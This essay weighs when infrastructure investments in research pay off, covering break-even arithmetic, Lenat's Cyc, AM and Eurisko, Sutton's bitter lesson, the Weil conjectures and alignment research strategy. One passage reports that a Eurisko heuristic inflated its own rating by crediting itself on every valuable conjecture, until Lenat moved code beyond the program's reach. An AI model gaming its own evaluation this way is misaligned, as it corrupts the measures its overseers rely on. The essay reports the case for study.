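# When enabling infrastructure bets in a research programme pay off

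## What an enabling bet is and when the arithmetic favours it

Research programmes often put off the problem they exist to solve and first build something that should make it easier. Astronomers build a telescope before they survey the sky. Biologists pool protein structures in a shared archive, and mathematicians rewrite old theorems in a language that a computer can check. Some of these investments changed their fields, while others took up decades of work from people who never returned to their original problem. Good and bad investments are hard to tell apart at the start and for a long time afterwards, because in both cases capable people are busy building and have put off the main problem.

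The *target problem* is the problem a research programme exists to solve. An *enabling bet* is an investment in tools, data, formal languages or theory that researchers make because they expect it to make the target problem easier later. It is a bet because the investment comes first and the benefit may never come.

Suppose someone wants to build their own kitchen cabinets and first spends a winter fitting out a workshop in the garage. The cabinets are the target problem, and the workshop is the enabling bet. The *return path* is the stated route by which the finished infrastructure will serve the target problem, such as a plan to use the new saw in April to cut twenty cabinet doors. If the half-equipped workshop lets the owner mend a neighbour's gate in the meantime, that is an *intermediate payoff*, a benefit that reaches users before the infrastructure is complete. But if April comes and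 the owner puts off the cabinets to add better dust extraction, and then a bigger bench, the workshop has become a *detour*, which is enabling work that keeps growing while its use on the target problem keeps being postponed.

### Kinds of infrastructure

Instruments such as microscopes, wind tunnels and computers are the most familiar kind of enabling bet. They cost a lot up front, need staff, and wear out. Their owners can at least count the hours of use, though many do not. *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions* (2025), a paper on university computing, cites figures for 69 research computing centres, of which 41 measured usage and only 32 measured return on investment. The paper criticises many such centres for taking the value of their machines on faith, even though a university has to weigh those machines against a microscope or a wind tunnel.

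Datasets are different because they cost almost nothing to copy, so the users can far outnumber the builders, and because half a dataset is usually still useful. The danger is that the collectors record the wrong data for their question, or choose a question that nobody ends up asking.

Formal languages and libraries are bodies of statements that a computer can check or reason with. One example is an *ontology*, which in computing means a formal catalogue of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. Another is Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to encode common-sense knowledge by hand. Entries in such a library depend on one another, so an early design mistake is hard to undo, and it is unclear whether the first tenth of the library is useful without the rest.

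Theory, meaning definitions, theorems and concepts, is cheap to store and does not wear out. It is also the kind of infrastructure for which a delivery date means least. The owner of a wind tunnel knows when it is running, but it is much less clear when a theory of rational agency is finished, or what would count as the theory working.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a tool costs F to build and cuts the cost of solving one problem from c to c′. Solving N problems without the tool costs N × c. Solving them with it costs F + N × c′. The tool therefore pays only if

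N > F / (c − c′).

In the garage, F might be six hours spent on a jig, a guide that holds the wood so every cut is the same. If the jig cuts the work on each door from two hours to an hour and a half, it breaks even at 6 / 0.5 = 12 doors. Overall, it saves four hours on a kitchen with twenty doors and loses two hours on one with eight.

The formula is simple, and people mostly go wrong in choosing its inputs, starting with c. It should be the cost under the best rival method, the *baseline*, not the cost with no method at all. In a 1996 report for NIST, the US standards institute, the economist Edwin Mansfield describes an oil company whose analysts began every valuation of a new technology by identifying the next-best existing alternative. An executive there said this step might seem obvious but was critical.

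The baseline, c, can also fall because of work done outside the programme. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper from 1999, works out an example. If the computing power that a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months, anyone facing a calculation of more than about 26 months will finish sooner by waiting and buying a faster machine later. For a five-year calculation, the best wait is about 22 months, and the answer arrives a year early. An enabling bet has to beat the value of c when the tool is ready, which may be much lower than today's.

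N should count only the problems that people will actually bring to the tool. This makes the bet harder to justify for a programme with one large target problem. Defenders of such a programme often say the problem is out of reach without the tool, which amounts to setting c to infinity and makes almost any F look acceptable. The argument is valid, but it depends entirely on the claim that no other route exists, and the formula can't be used to check that claim.

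### Failure, obsolescence and deadlines

So far we have assumed that the tool will work and stay useful. Let p be the chance that it works, h the chance in any one year that something else makes it obsolete, and T the number of years it takes to build. The chance of having a useful tool when the build is finished is p × (1 − h)^T.

Consider a tool that takes four years to build, with a 60% chance of working and a 15% chance each year of becoming obsolete. The chance that nothing overtakes it during the build is 0.85^4, or about 52%, so the chance that it works and is still useful when finished is 0.6 × 0.52, or about 31%. Because the builders use the same resources whether or not they succeed, the benefit of success must exceed about 3.2 times the value of those resources (1 / 0.31) to justify the bet.

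Suppose a laboratory spends $4 million on a tool that cuts the cost per problem from $500,000 to $300,000. The tool would break even after 20 problems if there were no risk, but with these risks it needs 64.

A tool can also become obsolete after delivery. At a rate of 15% a year, it lasts a little under seven years on average, so the laboratory has to bring it nearly ten problems a year to reach 64. If solutions are also worth nothing after a deadline ten years from the start, the average useful life drops to about four years, and the laboratory needs more than fifteen problems a year.

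The 15% yearly chance that a research tool becomes pointless is a placeholder, taken from economists who study how fast corporate research loses its value. *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, a review by the economist Bronwyn Hall, notes that most earlier work assumed a constant rate, usually 15%, although the true rate varies and responds to competition. *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (Li and Hall, 2016) estimated the rate for ten research-intensive US industries and found most of them above 15%. Pharmaceuticals had the lowest rate, and the car industry's was 73%. These figures track how fast a firm's profit from its research fades, partly because rivals catch up, but a tool that rivals have copied may still be perfectly good for science.

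The 60% has to cover more than engineering. Mansfield calculates an industrial project's chance of success by multiplying three probabilities: that it succeeds technically, that the firm then brings it to market, and that it then makes money. At one drug laboratory, 76% of 79 projects reached technical completion. At that rate, if researchers take up a finished tool four times in five, the joint chance is about 60% before the third step is counted. The second step corresponds to the return path, and firms seem to have been bad at it. Executives at 18 companies told Mansfield's team that about 50% more projects would have succeeded economically if the marketing and production staff had exploited the results properly.

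The four years is probably the least certain number in the example. In Mansfield's study of two drug firms, projects took on average 1.6 times as long as planned at one firm and nearly 3 times as long at the other, and more ambitious projects tended to overrun by more. At those ratios, four years would become 6.4 or 11.8.

| Change to the example | Chance of a useful tool | Benefit must exceed cost by a factor of |
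|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 3.2 |
| Build takes two years | 43% | 2.3 |
| Build takes 6.4 years | 21% | 4.7 |
| Build takes 11.8 years | 9% | 11.3 |
| Obsolescence at 30% a year | 14% | 6.9 |

The last column uses final costs, which overran by factors of 1.8 and 2.1 at the same two firms. Against the budget the funder originally approved, the 4.7 rises to more than 8 and the 11.3 to 24. The data are from the 1960s and 1970s and concern drugs, which Mansfield regretted, though the few research executives he asked in the 1990s thought forecasting had not improved.

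No one can estimate the benefit very closely either. *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) concludes that the value of one particular facility is far harder to establish than the value of such investment in general. Mansfield found that, even a year after development had ended, one large firm's profit forecasts were wrong by a factor of two or more for half its new processes and 62% of its new products. With errors that large, the calculation is more useful for rejecting weak proposals than for confirming strong ones. If a plan needs a factor of 3.2, an estimate of 1.5 is a strong reason to reject it, but an estimate of 4 shows only that it might be worthwhile.

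### What an intermediate payoff changes

Suppose the laboratory can release part of its tool after one year, this part provides a quarter of the whole benefit, and the chance of working stays at 60%. The early part faces only one year of possible obsolescence, so the expected share of the benefit rises from 31% to 36% and the required factor falls from 3.2 to about 2.8. A small first part is usually also more likely to work. If its chance of working is 90%, the factor falls to about 2.3, as low as if the laboratory had halved the build time.

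The larger effect comes when early users value the releases for their own purposes. If their benefit covers the cost of the work, the programme breaks even even if the return path never holds, and any progress on the target problem is a bonus. An early release also gives the funder something to examine before paying for the next part, which is the first reason to fund in stages.

The risk is that a team spends its time meeting users' requests and prospers for years without getting any closer to the target problem, while its growth looks like success from outside.

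### Why the question presses in AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The glossary definition in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities from an international meeting of scientists, covers intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that current work mostly emphasises behaviour. Enabling bets in the field include developing a mathematical theory of what an agent is, working towards formal proofs that a system is safe, and trying to read the internal workings of trained models.

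Two of the quantities in the arithmetic are unusually troublesome here. One is the deadline. A tool for aligning very capable AI has to be ready before such AI arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario. As Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises it, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion yielding AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Suppose a four-year build starts at the end of 2026 and is worthless if such AI comes first. Erdil's figure lifts the required factor from 3.2 to at least 4, and Kokotajlo's lifts it to at least 6.4. (At least, because both figures cover only the first half of the build. On the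 other side, fast progress would bring obsolescence and the deadline together, so multiplying the two risks counts some of the loss twice.)

The philosopher Toby Ord draws a more encouraging conclusion from the same uncertainty. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to pay off keeps 80% of its value. Ord infers that people in the field probably underrate slow work, including foundational research. But that 80% figure accounts only for the deadline. When the 60% and the 15% are also included, a five-year build needs a factor of about 4.7. Ord also notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, which is roughly the margin required.

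The other troublesome quantity is h, because the systems that researchers want to align change while the tools are being built. Nine years before Ord's essay there were no large language models, the text-producing systems that now dominate AI, and no transformers, the network design underneath them. To stay useful, a tool that depended on the designs of that time would have had to work on the new ones too. Benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) also date quickly. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, developers and researchers regularly introduce new ones, improve on them, game them and saturate them. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel points to evidence that AI is already accelerating AI research, and now expects systems to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. If that is right, h goes up and the deadline moves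 closer, but T may also fall, since the same systems can help build the tools.

Whether to start now or later is a separate question. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues for early work, other things equal, partly because extra effort brings diminishing returns and more people will join later. But Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argues that specific research done early could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later, because it may address the wrong problem or later researchers may do it more easily with tools that do not exist yet. Ord thinks general-purpose resources are less affected because people can apply them to whatever proves important. By that reasoning, an alignment tool that works on many kinds of AI system is a better early bet than one that fits a single design,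 if such generality is achievable.

Researchers may also build infrastructure to avoid harder problems. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a critical post from December 2024, describes a tendency among newcomers to gravitate towards easy things and away from hard ones. An enabling project can make this look respectable, because it shows visible progress and has a stated connection to the target problem that no one has to test yet.

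There are three competing views on what a programme should do. Advocates of foundations first think some target problems will stay out of reach until someone lays the groundwork, so researchers should lay it even if that means years without results. Advocates of direct work think researchers should attack the target problem with the tools they have and build only what they find is missing. Advocates of staged funding doubt that anyone can tell in advance which bets will succeed, so they want funders to release money in instalments, each depending on a test whose date and pass mark the funders set beforehand.

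## The case for laying foundations first

People favour laying foundations first for a particular problem when they think that every direct attempt to solve it has failed for the same reason, and that the next attempts will fail too unless someone deals with that reason first. Douglas Lenat, the American computer scientist who started Cyc, came to this view after two of his own programs stopped producing new discoveries.

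### AM and Eurisko

AM, or Automated Mathematician, was Lenat's doctoral project of 1976. He gave it about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred *heuristics*, rules of thumb about what is worth trying next, and let it explore with no theorem to prove. The program kept a list of tasks, scored each by the reasons for doing it, and took the highest. If AM looked for examples of a concept and found very few, one heuristic was to try a looser version of the concept. If some but not most of the examples also belonged to a second concept, another heuristic was to define the overlap as a new concept. Every new concept brought new tasks. In this way AM reached the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), although Lenat watched the output and gave the concepts their familiar names.

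After that the finds became rarer, and eventually nothing on the list scored high enough to be worth doing.

Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), explains why AM's way of making new concepts worked well at first and then mostly failed. AM stored each concept as a short piece of LISP code that tested whether something was an example, and it made new concepts by altering that code. The test for "set of sets" checks that the thing is a set and that every member is a set. Changing "set" to "list" gives a test for a list of lists, which is also a reasonable thing to study. Because LISP has deep roots in mathematics, small changes to a two-line definition often produced something meaningful. But AM built later concepts out of earlier ones, so the definitions grew to half a page, and most changes to code that long produce meaningless results.

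Lenat's remedy was Eurisko, which treated heuristics as one more subject to explore, so that new fields could get new rules. For years this went badly, because the code for many heuristics ran to more than a page. Lenat's group then broke the rules into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and useful heuristics began to appear. Eurisko designed the fleets that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Nobody on the project had played the game before the first win. (Lenat split the credit 60–40 in his own favour, since he went through the program's output each morning and threw out the bad rules.)

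Eurisko ran for several thousand hours of computing time in half a dozen fields, and then it stalled too.

### The argument from exhaustion

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford compared the two programs to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the trees. Lenat had expected to run short of computing time, and had rather hoped that the obstacle would be finding better representations. He now decided that the programs had too little knowledge. They lacked what he called consensus reality, such as the facts that water flows downhill, that living things get diseases, and that a person lives for one continuous stretch of time.

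Facts about water can help a program design ships, partly by giving it material for analogies. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, imagine a doctor who is stuck and starts to think of an infection as an enemy army. The doctor might contain it, or let it win a skirmish to learn how it behaves. A program that had a rule about infiltrators weakening an army from within, but no medical counterpart, could propose one. Every subject in a large knowledge base becomes a source of ideas for all the others, and a million entries allow a trillion pairings. AM and Eurisko had very little knowledge from which to draw analogies.

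The other part concerns learning. People mostly learn by attaching new facts to things they already know, so a program that knows little learns slowly. Lenat thought that every program yet written knew too little for longer search or cleverer learning to help, so people would have to type in the knowledge it lacked. Once the program knew enough to follow a text, it could learn faster by reading. AM-style discovery would come last, when the program had reached the limits of human knowledge.

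Lenat also estimated that the project would take under a million entries, about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and a decade. One of the estimates behind the million came from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who supposed that people store about four lasting memories an hour, or 800,000 over the 200,000 hours to adulthood. In terms of the break-even rule, Lenat accepted a large F and a long T because he took the effort of working without the tool to be infinite. He recalls that he and Mary Shepherd began "knowing we had little chance of success" but saw no alternative (Lenat, 1995).

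### The same argument about alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this argument to AI alignment in a 2018 dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem". It imagines a world where engineers can build powerful rockets but have no calculus or theory of orbits. A researcher is trying to work out how hard to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Her visitor thinks this is irrelevant because nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannonball, and asks about wind and explosions. She answers that nobody knows where to point the rocket even in the ideal case. She thinks understanding trajectories is the most urgent safety problem because it will probably take the longest to solve.

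An earlier MIRI essay, *Safety engineering target selection and alignment theory*, makes the case in plain prose. In the copy on the Future of Life Institute's website, it separates alignment in this sense from two other jobs, which it compares to getting a rocket off the ground safely and choosing its landing site. Sceptics used to ask MIRI a question much like "what bad thing happens to your rocket if you don't develop calculus?" about topics such as logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from known facts. MIRI's worry was that nobody could write a program that would reliably pursue even one simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, on an imaginary computer of enormous power. This was a more basic problem than a particular AI system crashing for lack of the theory.

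In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that he expects an AI system's abilities to start carrying over to a wide range of new situations at some point, while the good behaviour it showed in training does not. He compares this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, yet people became clever and invented birth control. Soares goes through about a dozen plans by other researchers and asks whether each would remove this obstacle if it succeeded. He thinks training AI to be truthful would not, because it assumes that someone can fix a system on a chosen goal, and truth is harder to specify than diamond. He also thinks that splitting AI into narrow services is an attempt to avoid the problem. In his view, the researcher John Wentworth's search for a common mathematical format behind concepts would remove the obstacle if it succeeded, although he doubts it will. He minds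 a plan's low chance of success much less than its being aimed at the wrong problem. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent agendas aimed at this obstacle, he would start to like the overall odds.

In a December 2024 post complaining of the field's drift towards easy problems, Wentworth offers an explanation for why so few people lay foundations first. He imagines two newcomers. One spends some months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, comes to understand why that is hard, sees that she has made no headway and moves to policy work. The other studies AI systems that debate each other, gets some small results and keeps his funding. He argues that as this repeats, the field fills up with people like the second. He also thinks people glimpse the real difficulty, see no way in, turn back to something easier within seconds and find reasons afterwards. He would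 recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist and keep them in a community mostly separate from the present one.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has done research at MIRI, gives advice to people who want to try anyway. His main exercise is to invent a complete design for a useful and safe AI, then attack it until they find the fundamental reason it cannot work. He suggests doing this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would, and on complete designs, because someone who studies a single part can always assume that another part deals with the difficulty. He also advises drawing the broadest possible lesson from each failure. He warns that the important problems are hard to explain to outsiders, so they bring less money and fewer jobs, and that some people who try will find they aren't suited to the work.

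David Manheim's 2023 defence of mathematical safety research assumes much less, and does not depend on direct work failing. He grants that such research is unlikely to make AI safe within a few years, but argues that it has intermediate benefits. Theorists identified many topics in machine-learning safety years earlier, he points out, and their arguments keep coming up in policy discussions. He also thinks theory could be useful later. If ordinary methods and human oversight can control roughly human-level systems for a decade or two, theory has that long to mature before far more capable systems arrive. The historical argument is the weak point, since practitioners might have run into the same problems without the theorists' help.

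### Testing the premises

Apart from Manheim, these writers assume that direct attempts fail for one common reason, that someone can identify it, and that feedback on the target problem comes too late or is misleading.

Lenat gave three different explanations for AM's failure, which casts doubt on the idea that one can name the reason for such a failure. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* recounts that he first thought AM failed because it could not find new heuristics. He then blamed the mismatch between the heuristics and the language he had written them in. His 1983 paper lists four things that might have kept AM going but does not include a large stock of common knowledge, the lack of which became his whole diagnosis two years later. He reached each new diagnosis after the previous remedy failed, as is normal in debugging, but the third remedy was too big to try out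 before committing to it. Meanwhile, Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) drew the older lesson from the same programs, that a discovery program needs a close match between the form of its representations and their meaning. The evidence was not enough to choose between the diagnoses, because it came from two programs by one man, and critics had complained that the published account of AM was too vague to let them rebuild it.

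He was still partly right, because knowledge turned out to matter enormously. Large language models have a great deal of it, but they got it by training on text, with no hand-coded stage beforehand. Lenat and Feigenbaum had considered something like this and dismissed it, listing "If only our neural net were big enough" among the things their colleagues wished were true. Researchers can correctly identify what is missing and still be wrong about the only way to get it, and the second mistake does more damage.

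In alignment, the common reason is a forecast. When Soares wrote, no system had gone through the transition he describes, so nobody had watched a plan fail at it. His evidence is an argument and a comparison with evolution. He raises the obvious objection himself, that natural selection made no effort to align anyone with anything, so even a little effort might do much better. He answers that he has looked at many clever ideas of this sort and can see that they would fail, which won't persuade a reader who can't see it. Theorists also disagree about where the central difficulty lies. Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment theorist, once published 27 points of disagreement with Yudkowsky. In his post, Wentworth assumes that most of the field is looking in the wrong place and explains how that came about.

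The premise about feedback seems the strongest of the three. Soares predicts trouble only at the transition and does not expect much more warning than we already have, so good behaviour in present models is weak evidence on whether he is right. Stuart Armstrong, who works on how AI systems should extend their goals to unfamiliar situations, replied that after many years in the area he thought philosophy and mathematics had little more to offer, perhaps temporarily. He expected his group to learn more from experiments, even about theory. One such experiment uses pictures of a smiling face with the word "sad" written across it to test whether an image classifier can detect that its training labels could refer to either the face or the word. Soares thought this worth doing but couldn't see how it was relevant to a far more capable system.

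A lack of feedback hurts theory at least as much as it hurts experiment, which the rocket comparison makes easy to overlook. Newton could check his account of gravity against the Moon and the planets centuries before anyone sent a rocket into space. Alignment theorists have no comparable check. Some reply that careful thought supplies its own feedback because bad ideas fail under scrutiny, but this is much less clearly true of definitions than of proofs.

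Lenat would have sided with Armstrong here. He and Feigenbaum wrote that "formalizing has never driven any early science along" and attributed the urge to formalize to physics envy, whereas Wentworth wants physicists. Lenat and Feigenbaum's foundation was a large body of facts, which they would test by running programs on it.

### Work that outsiders cannot judge

If good early work can go years without visible results, people doing worthless work can use that as an excuse. Defenders cite Darwin and Einstein, who are known because they succeeded. Both went years without publishable results on their main question, but nobody has counted the people who spent ten years the same way and found nothing. Wentworth's separate community could make this worse, because it would remove both the rewards for easy output and the colleagues most likely to say that a line of work is going nowhere.

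Judging one's own work is risky too. One of the first new heuristics in Lenat's program Eurisko rose to nearly the maximum rating. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had to move part of the code to where the program could not alter it. He also criticised PUP5, an early program of his, because it could not avoid producing the one result he had built it to produce. It "succeeded", as he put it, but taught nobody anything about intelligence. He concluded that an experiment has to be able to surprise the person who runs it. Theorists could do something similar by saying beforehand which result would make them drop a line of work.

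Benson-Tilsen's exercise helps somewhat with this, because an outsider can at least see why a design broke and whether the researcher's later designs break for deeper reasons. He has also suggested starting small, with an ordinary job and five hours a week of thinking from scratch. Paying newcomers for one to four years would be a better test of whether they can contribute, but he admits it is expensive. Small trials limit how much a funder can lose on bad work, but they don't help the funder recognise good work.

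### What would count as failure

Lenat came closest to a public test. Under a million entries, in about a decade, should bring a significant gain in performance. But Lenat and colleagues had also written that the test would come once the system had accumulated enough specific knowledge, and a builder can always say that it needs more. (Cyc ran decades past the date.)

Soares has a clear criterion for success, an AI that predictably maximises diamond after its abilities have begun to generalise, but no comparable criterion for failure. At the previous decade's pace, with three to six people, he would expect MIRI-style research to take a century. Even if speed rose in proportion to headcount, which rarely happens in research, fifty people would need six to twelve years. He and Yudkowsky have since concluded that their own past alignment research failed, so people inside such a programme can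 conclude that it has failed, though slowly.

Wentworth asks whether a piece of work will still apply once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and much else has changed. The question is sensible, but it can mostly be answered only in hindsight. Benson-Tilsen discusses failure in terms of single designs and people, and thinks most of those who try will notice fairly soon that they are making no progress. Only Manheim gives conditions that a funder could check today. His case weakens if work on language-model safety is short of money, or if the mathematicians would do just as well at machine learning. In 2023 he thought neither was true.

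## The case for working on the target problem directly

Lenat concluded from his stalled programs that people would have to type common sense into a computer before machines could learn quickly. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what works), reviewed the same decades of AI research and concluded nearly the opposite.

### The bitter lesson

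In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use a lot of computation have far outperformed methods that encode human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. Within a single project, researchers treat computing power as fixed, so the obvious way to improve results is to build in what people know about the subject. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and a clever method that can't use it falls behind a simple one that can.

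Most chess researchers tried to build knowledge of the game's structure into their programs, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Those researchers complained that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Much the same happened in Go 20 years later, except that programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in the 1970s, entrants that used statistical models and much more computation beat those that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or other features they had chosen themselves, but neural networks that learned their own features did much better.

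In each case Sutton describes, building knowledge into a system helps at first and is satisfying to do, but the gains level off and the breakthrough eventually comes from an approach that scales with computing power. Researchers are slow to accept this because they have committed themselves to building in knowledge.

If Sutton is right, building a store of human knowledge in advance is a poor bet. In the break-even rule, the benefit of a tool depends on c, the cost under the best rival method. When the rival is search or learning, c falls with the price of computing, while a hand-built store improves only as fast as people can write entries. After ten years of building, the store may no longer save anything. Sutton adds that knowledge-based methods tend to become complicated in ways that make it harder to use extra computing power, so the store can also delay its owners' move to the better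 method. He would build in only the methods that let a system discover things for itself.

This argument counts against one kind of enabling bet, but not all of them, since search and learning are general tools too. It supports direct work because researchers discovered they were wrong by testing methods on the target problem. A chess program wins or loses, and a speech recogniser gets the word right or wrong, so nobody could ignore the unfashionable method for long once it started performing better. People who spend ten years improving a tool without trying it on the target problem get no such warning.

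The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites two later studies in Sutton's favour. One found strong adherence to his principles in 20 years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference, though this may partly reflect fashion among researchers. The other, which is better evidence, found that across a variety of environments, general techniques for stabilising training did significantly better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning.

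It is less clear how far Sutton's lesson extends. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for it to hold. Sutton's examples are favourable because a program can play unlimited games against itself, and recorded speech and photographs exist in huge quantities. His history is a much weaker guide to problems that have neither a score nor a supply of examples.

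### Will today's techniques be needed later?

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has asked whether present work on alignment will suffer the same fate as those hand-designed vision programs. He concedes that even if every technique proposed so far worked as well as it possibly could, he would not be confident of aligning a superintelligent system that could compete with unaligned ones. For instance, even the best possible human-readable explanation of everything a neural network does would not help if the network relied on concepts too complicated or alien for any human to understand, and he thinks such concepts probably exist.

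He still sees several reasons to work on these limited techniques. They may be enough for slightly superhuman systems, which could then take over the alignment research. They may also work better in practice than theory suggests, because networks might happen to organise their computations conveniently. Later schemes may need them as parts, since many proposals require some way to see inside a model. In his view, training a model on human feedback doesn't solve the whole problem, but it is a step towards methods in which an AI system assists the human judges. The people and organisations doing this work also learn how to run the large machine-learning projects that better schemes will probably require.

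However, someone may later invent an elegant theory-based scheme that handles all these subproblems as special cases. The earlier work on them would then have been wasted, much as deep learning has made a lot of vision and language research look wasted. Shlegeris thinks the field needs both good approaches and people who know how to make them work. He concluded that he should scale up applied research while colleagues looked for better ideas, partly because he expected most of the total work to be applied. One reader replied that this sounded like a way to avoid admitting that an approach has no hope of working.

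The comparison with deep learning shows that later work can make earlier work pointless, but it doesn't show theory overtaking practice. In vision, a general method that did better on actual photographs replaced much of the careful human thought about what seeing consists of. Some of the older work survived, including convolution, which Sutton himself names. It is a network design that applies the same small filter across the whole image.

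Direct work also loses less value if it later becomes redundant, because a technique that helps with present systems is useful in the meantime. If that benefit is enough to justify the work, it hardly matters whether something later makes the technique redundant. Infrastructure with no present use has only its later value, so whether it is worth building depends on its chance of becoming redundant, which nobody knows.

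### The Weil conjectures

In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (posted as Buck, 2020), Shlegeris wanted researchers to be able to trace the whole path from their work to a good outcome. He had once asked an AI safety researcher how a project would make powerful systems easier to align if it went as well as possible, and the researcher hadn't really thought about it.

Jeff Kaufman replied that much of academic research, including much of mathematics, consists of playing with poorly understood ideas, and that this might be the best route in AI safety too. Max Daniel gave the example of squaring the circle, the ancient problem of constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compass. The answer came about 2,000 years later from modern number theory. Daniel argued that if everyone working on the problem had needed an end-to-end plan, they might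 have kept drawing circles and never developed the theory. Kaufman then suggested that working on a problem directly is reasonable before many people have tried and failed. Daniel basically agreed, and said that work on one definite problem, the Weil conjectures, had produced a great deal of general theory. Shlegeris added that Andrew Wiles saw that a recent result might lead to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and then worked on it for seven years. Daniel pointed out that this would have failed 50 years earlier because the concepts did not yet exist.

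In 1949, the French mathematician André Weil published his conjectures about the number of solutions that equations have in finite number systems. A popular account from the Abel Prize (2021) uses the equation x² − y² = 3, counted modulo 5, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 5. The only numbers in this system are 0 to 4, and the equation has four solutions, such as x = 2, y = 1. None of these numbers has 2 as its square, so one can add a new number that does, much as mathematicians add a square root of −1 to the ordinary numbers. The larger system has 25 numbers, and the equation has 24 solutions in it.

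In this case the pattern is easy to find. Since x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y), any nonzero choice of x − y fixes x + y, so a system with 5ⁿ numbers gives 5ⁿ − 1 solutions: 4, 24, 124, 624 and so on. For most equations there is no such shortcut. Weil conjectured that the counts still follow strict rules whenever the solutions, including any "at infinity", form a smooth space. If the starting system has q numbers and the space has dimension d, then:

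- A finite list of fixed numbers determines every count. To get the count for the nth system, raise each number on the list to the nth power, add some of the results and subtract the others.
- The list is symmetrical, so that if a is on it, qᵈ / a is too.
- Every number on the list has a size that is a whole power of √q. This is the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.
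- The number of entries of each size equals the number of holes of a matching dimension in the shape that the same equations describe over the complex numbers.

Counting its two points at infinity, the example has 5ⁿ + 1 solutions, so its list is 5 and 1. The corresponding complex shape is a sphere, which has no loops, and the two entries come from its single piece and the hollow it encloses. A doughnut has these and two loops, which add two entries of size √q, so the count can differ from q + 1 by at most 2√q. An equation whose shape is a doughnut must therefore have between 2 and 10 solutions modulo 5.

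The link to holes was startling because a finite set of separate points has no obvious shape. *The Rising Sea* (McLarty, 2003) explains that topologists, who study shapes, already had a theorem for counting the points a map leaves fixed by looking at what the map does to the holes in a space. In these number systems, the solutions are exactly the points that stay fixed when every coordinate is raised to a certain power. If the theorem applied, much of the rest would be routine algebra. But mathematicians lacked a *cohomology theory*, an algebraic way of measuring holes, that worked on scattered points.

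Weil had already built new theory for the simpler case of curves. According to Milne (2015), in *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields*, Weil announced a proof in a three-page note in 1940. The methods he needed came from Italian geometers who worked with complex numbers, and he saw that to use them over finite fields "all the foundations would have to be redone". One obstacle was an object called the jacobian, which he could not fit into the standard kind of space. In 1941 he realised that he needed only a piece of it and a rule for combining its points, which led him to a new and more general idea of a geometric space. *The Riemann Hypothesis Part 3* (2019) also places the strategy before the new foundations.

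Jean-Pierre Serre took up the problem in higher dimensions around 1953 and soon recruited Alexander Grothendieck. In April 1958 Serre gave a seminar on a looser way to cover a space, using other spaces that lie over it as well as parts of it. At the end Grothendieck told him that this would give the missing cohomology in all dimensions. The resulting theory, étale cohomology, led in the 1960s to proofs of everything except the rule about sizes, which Grothendieck's student Pierre Deligne had proved by 1974. By then the theory had uses well beyond the conjectures. Milne quotes the mathematician Luc Illusie, who considers étale cohomology the part of Grothendieck's work that has most deeply influenced arithmetic geometry in fifty years.

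### Tools pulled by a problem

A tool is *pulled by a problem* when someone working on the problem meets a particular obstacle and builds something to remove it, as with Weil's new spaces and étale cohomology. It is *built ahead* when its makers predict what people will need later. Lenat's million entries were built this way.

The main advantage of a pulled tool is that its makers know what it has to do. Mathematicians could write down the properties of a suitable cohomology before they had one, and could show that any theory with those properties would yield several of the Weil conjectures. They could also rule out candidates. In the 1950s Serre explained to Grothendieck why no such theory could have rational or real coefficients. Lenat had no comparable way to know which facts common sense required, or when he had enough of them. The people building étale cohomology were also the people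 who wanted to use it, so take-up was not a problem.

A definite problem also makes it easier to see whether simpler methods would work. In 1959 Bernard Dwork unexpectedly used elementary methods to prove one of the Weil conjectures, that a finite list of numbers determines all the solution counts. That part of the problem clearly no longer needed a new cohomology theory. Mathematicians kept working on the theory because they wanted a fuller understanding and because the other conjectures were still open.

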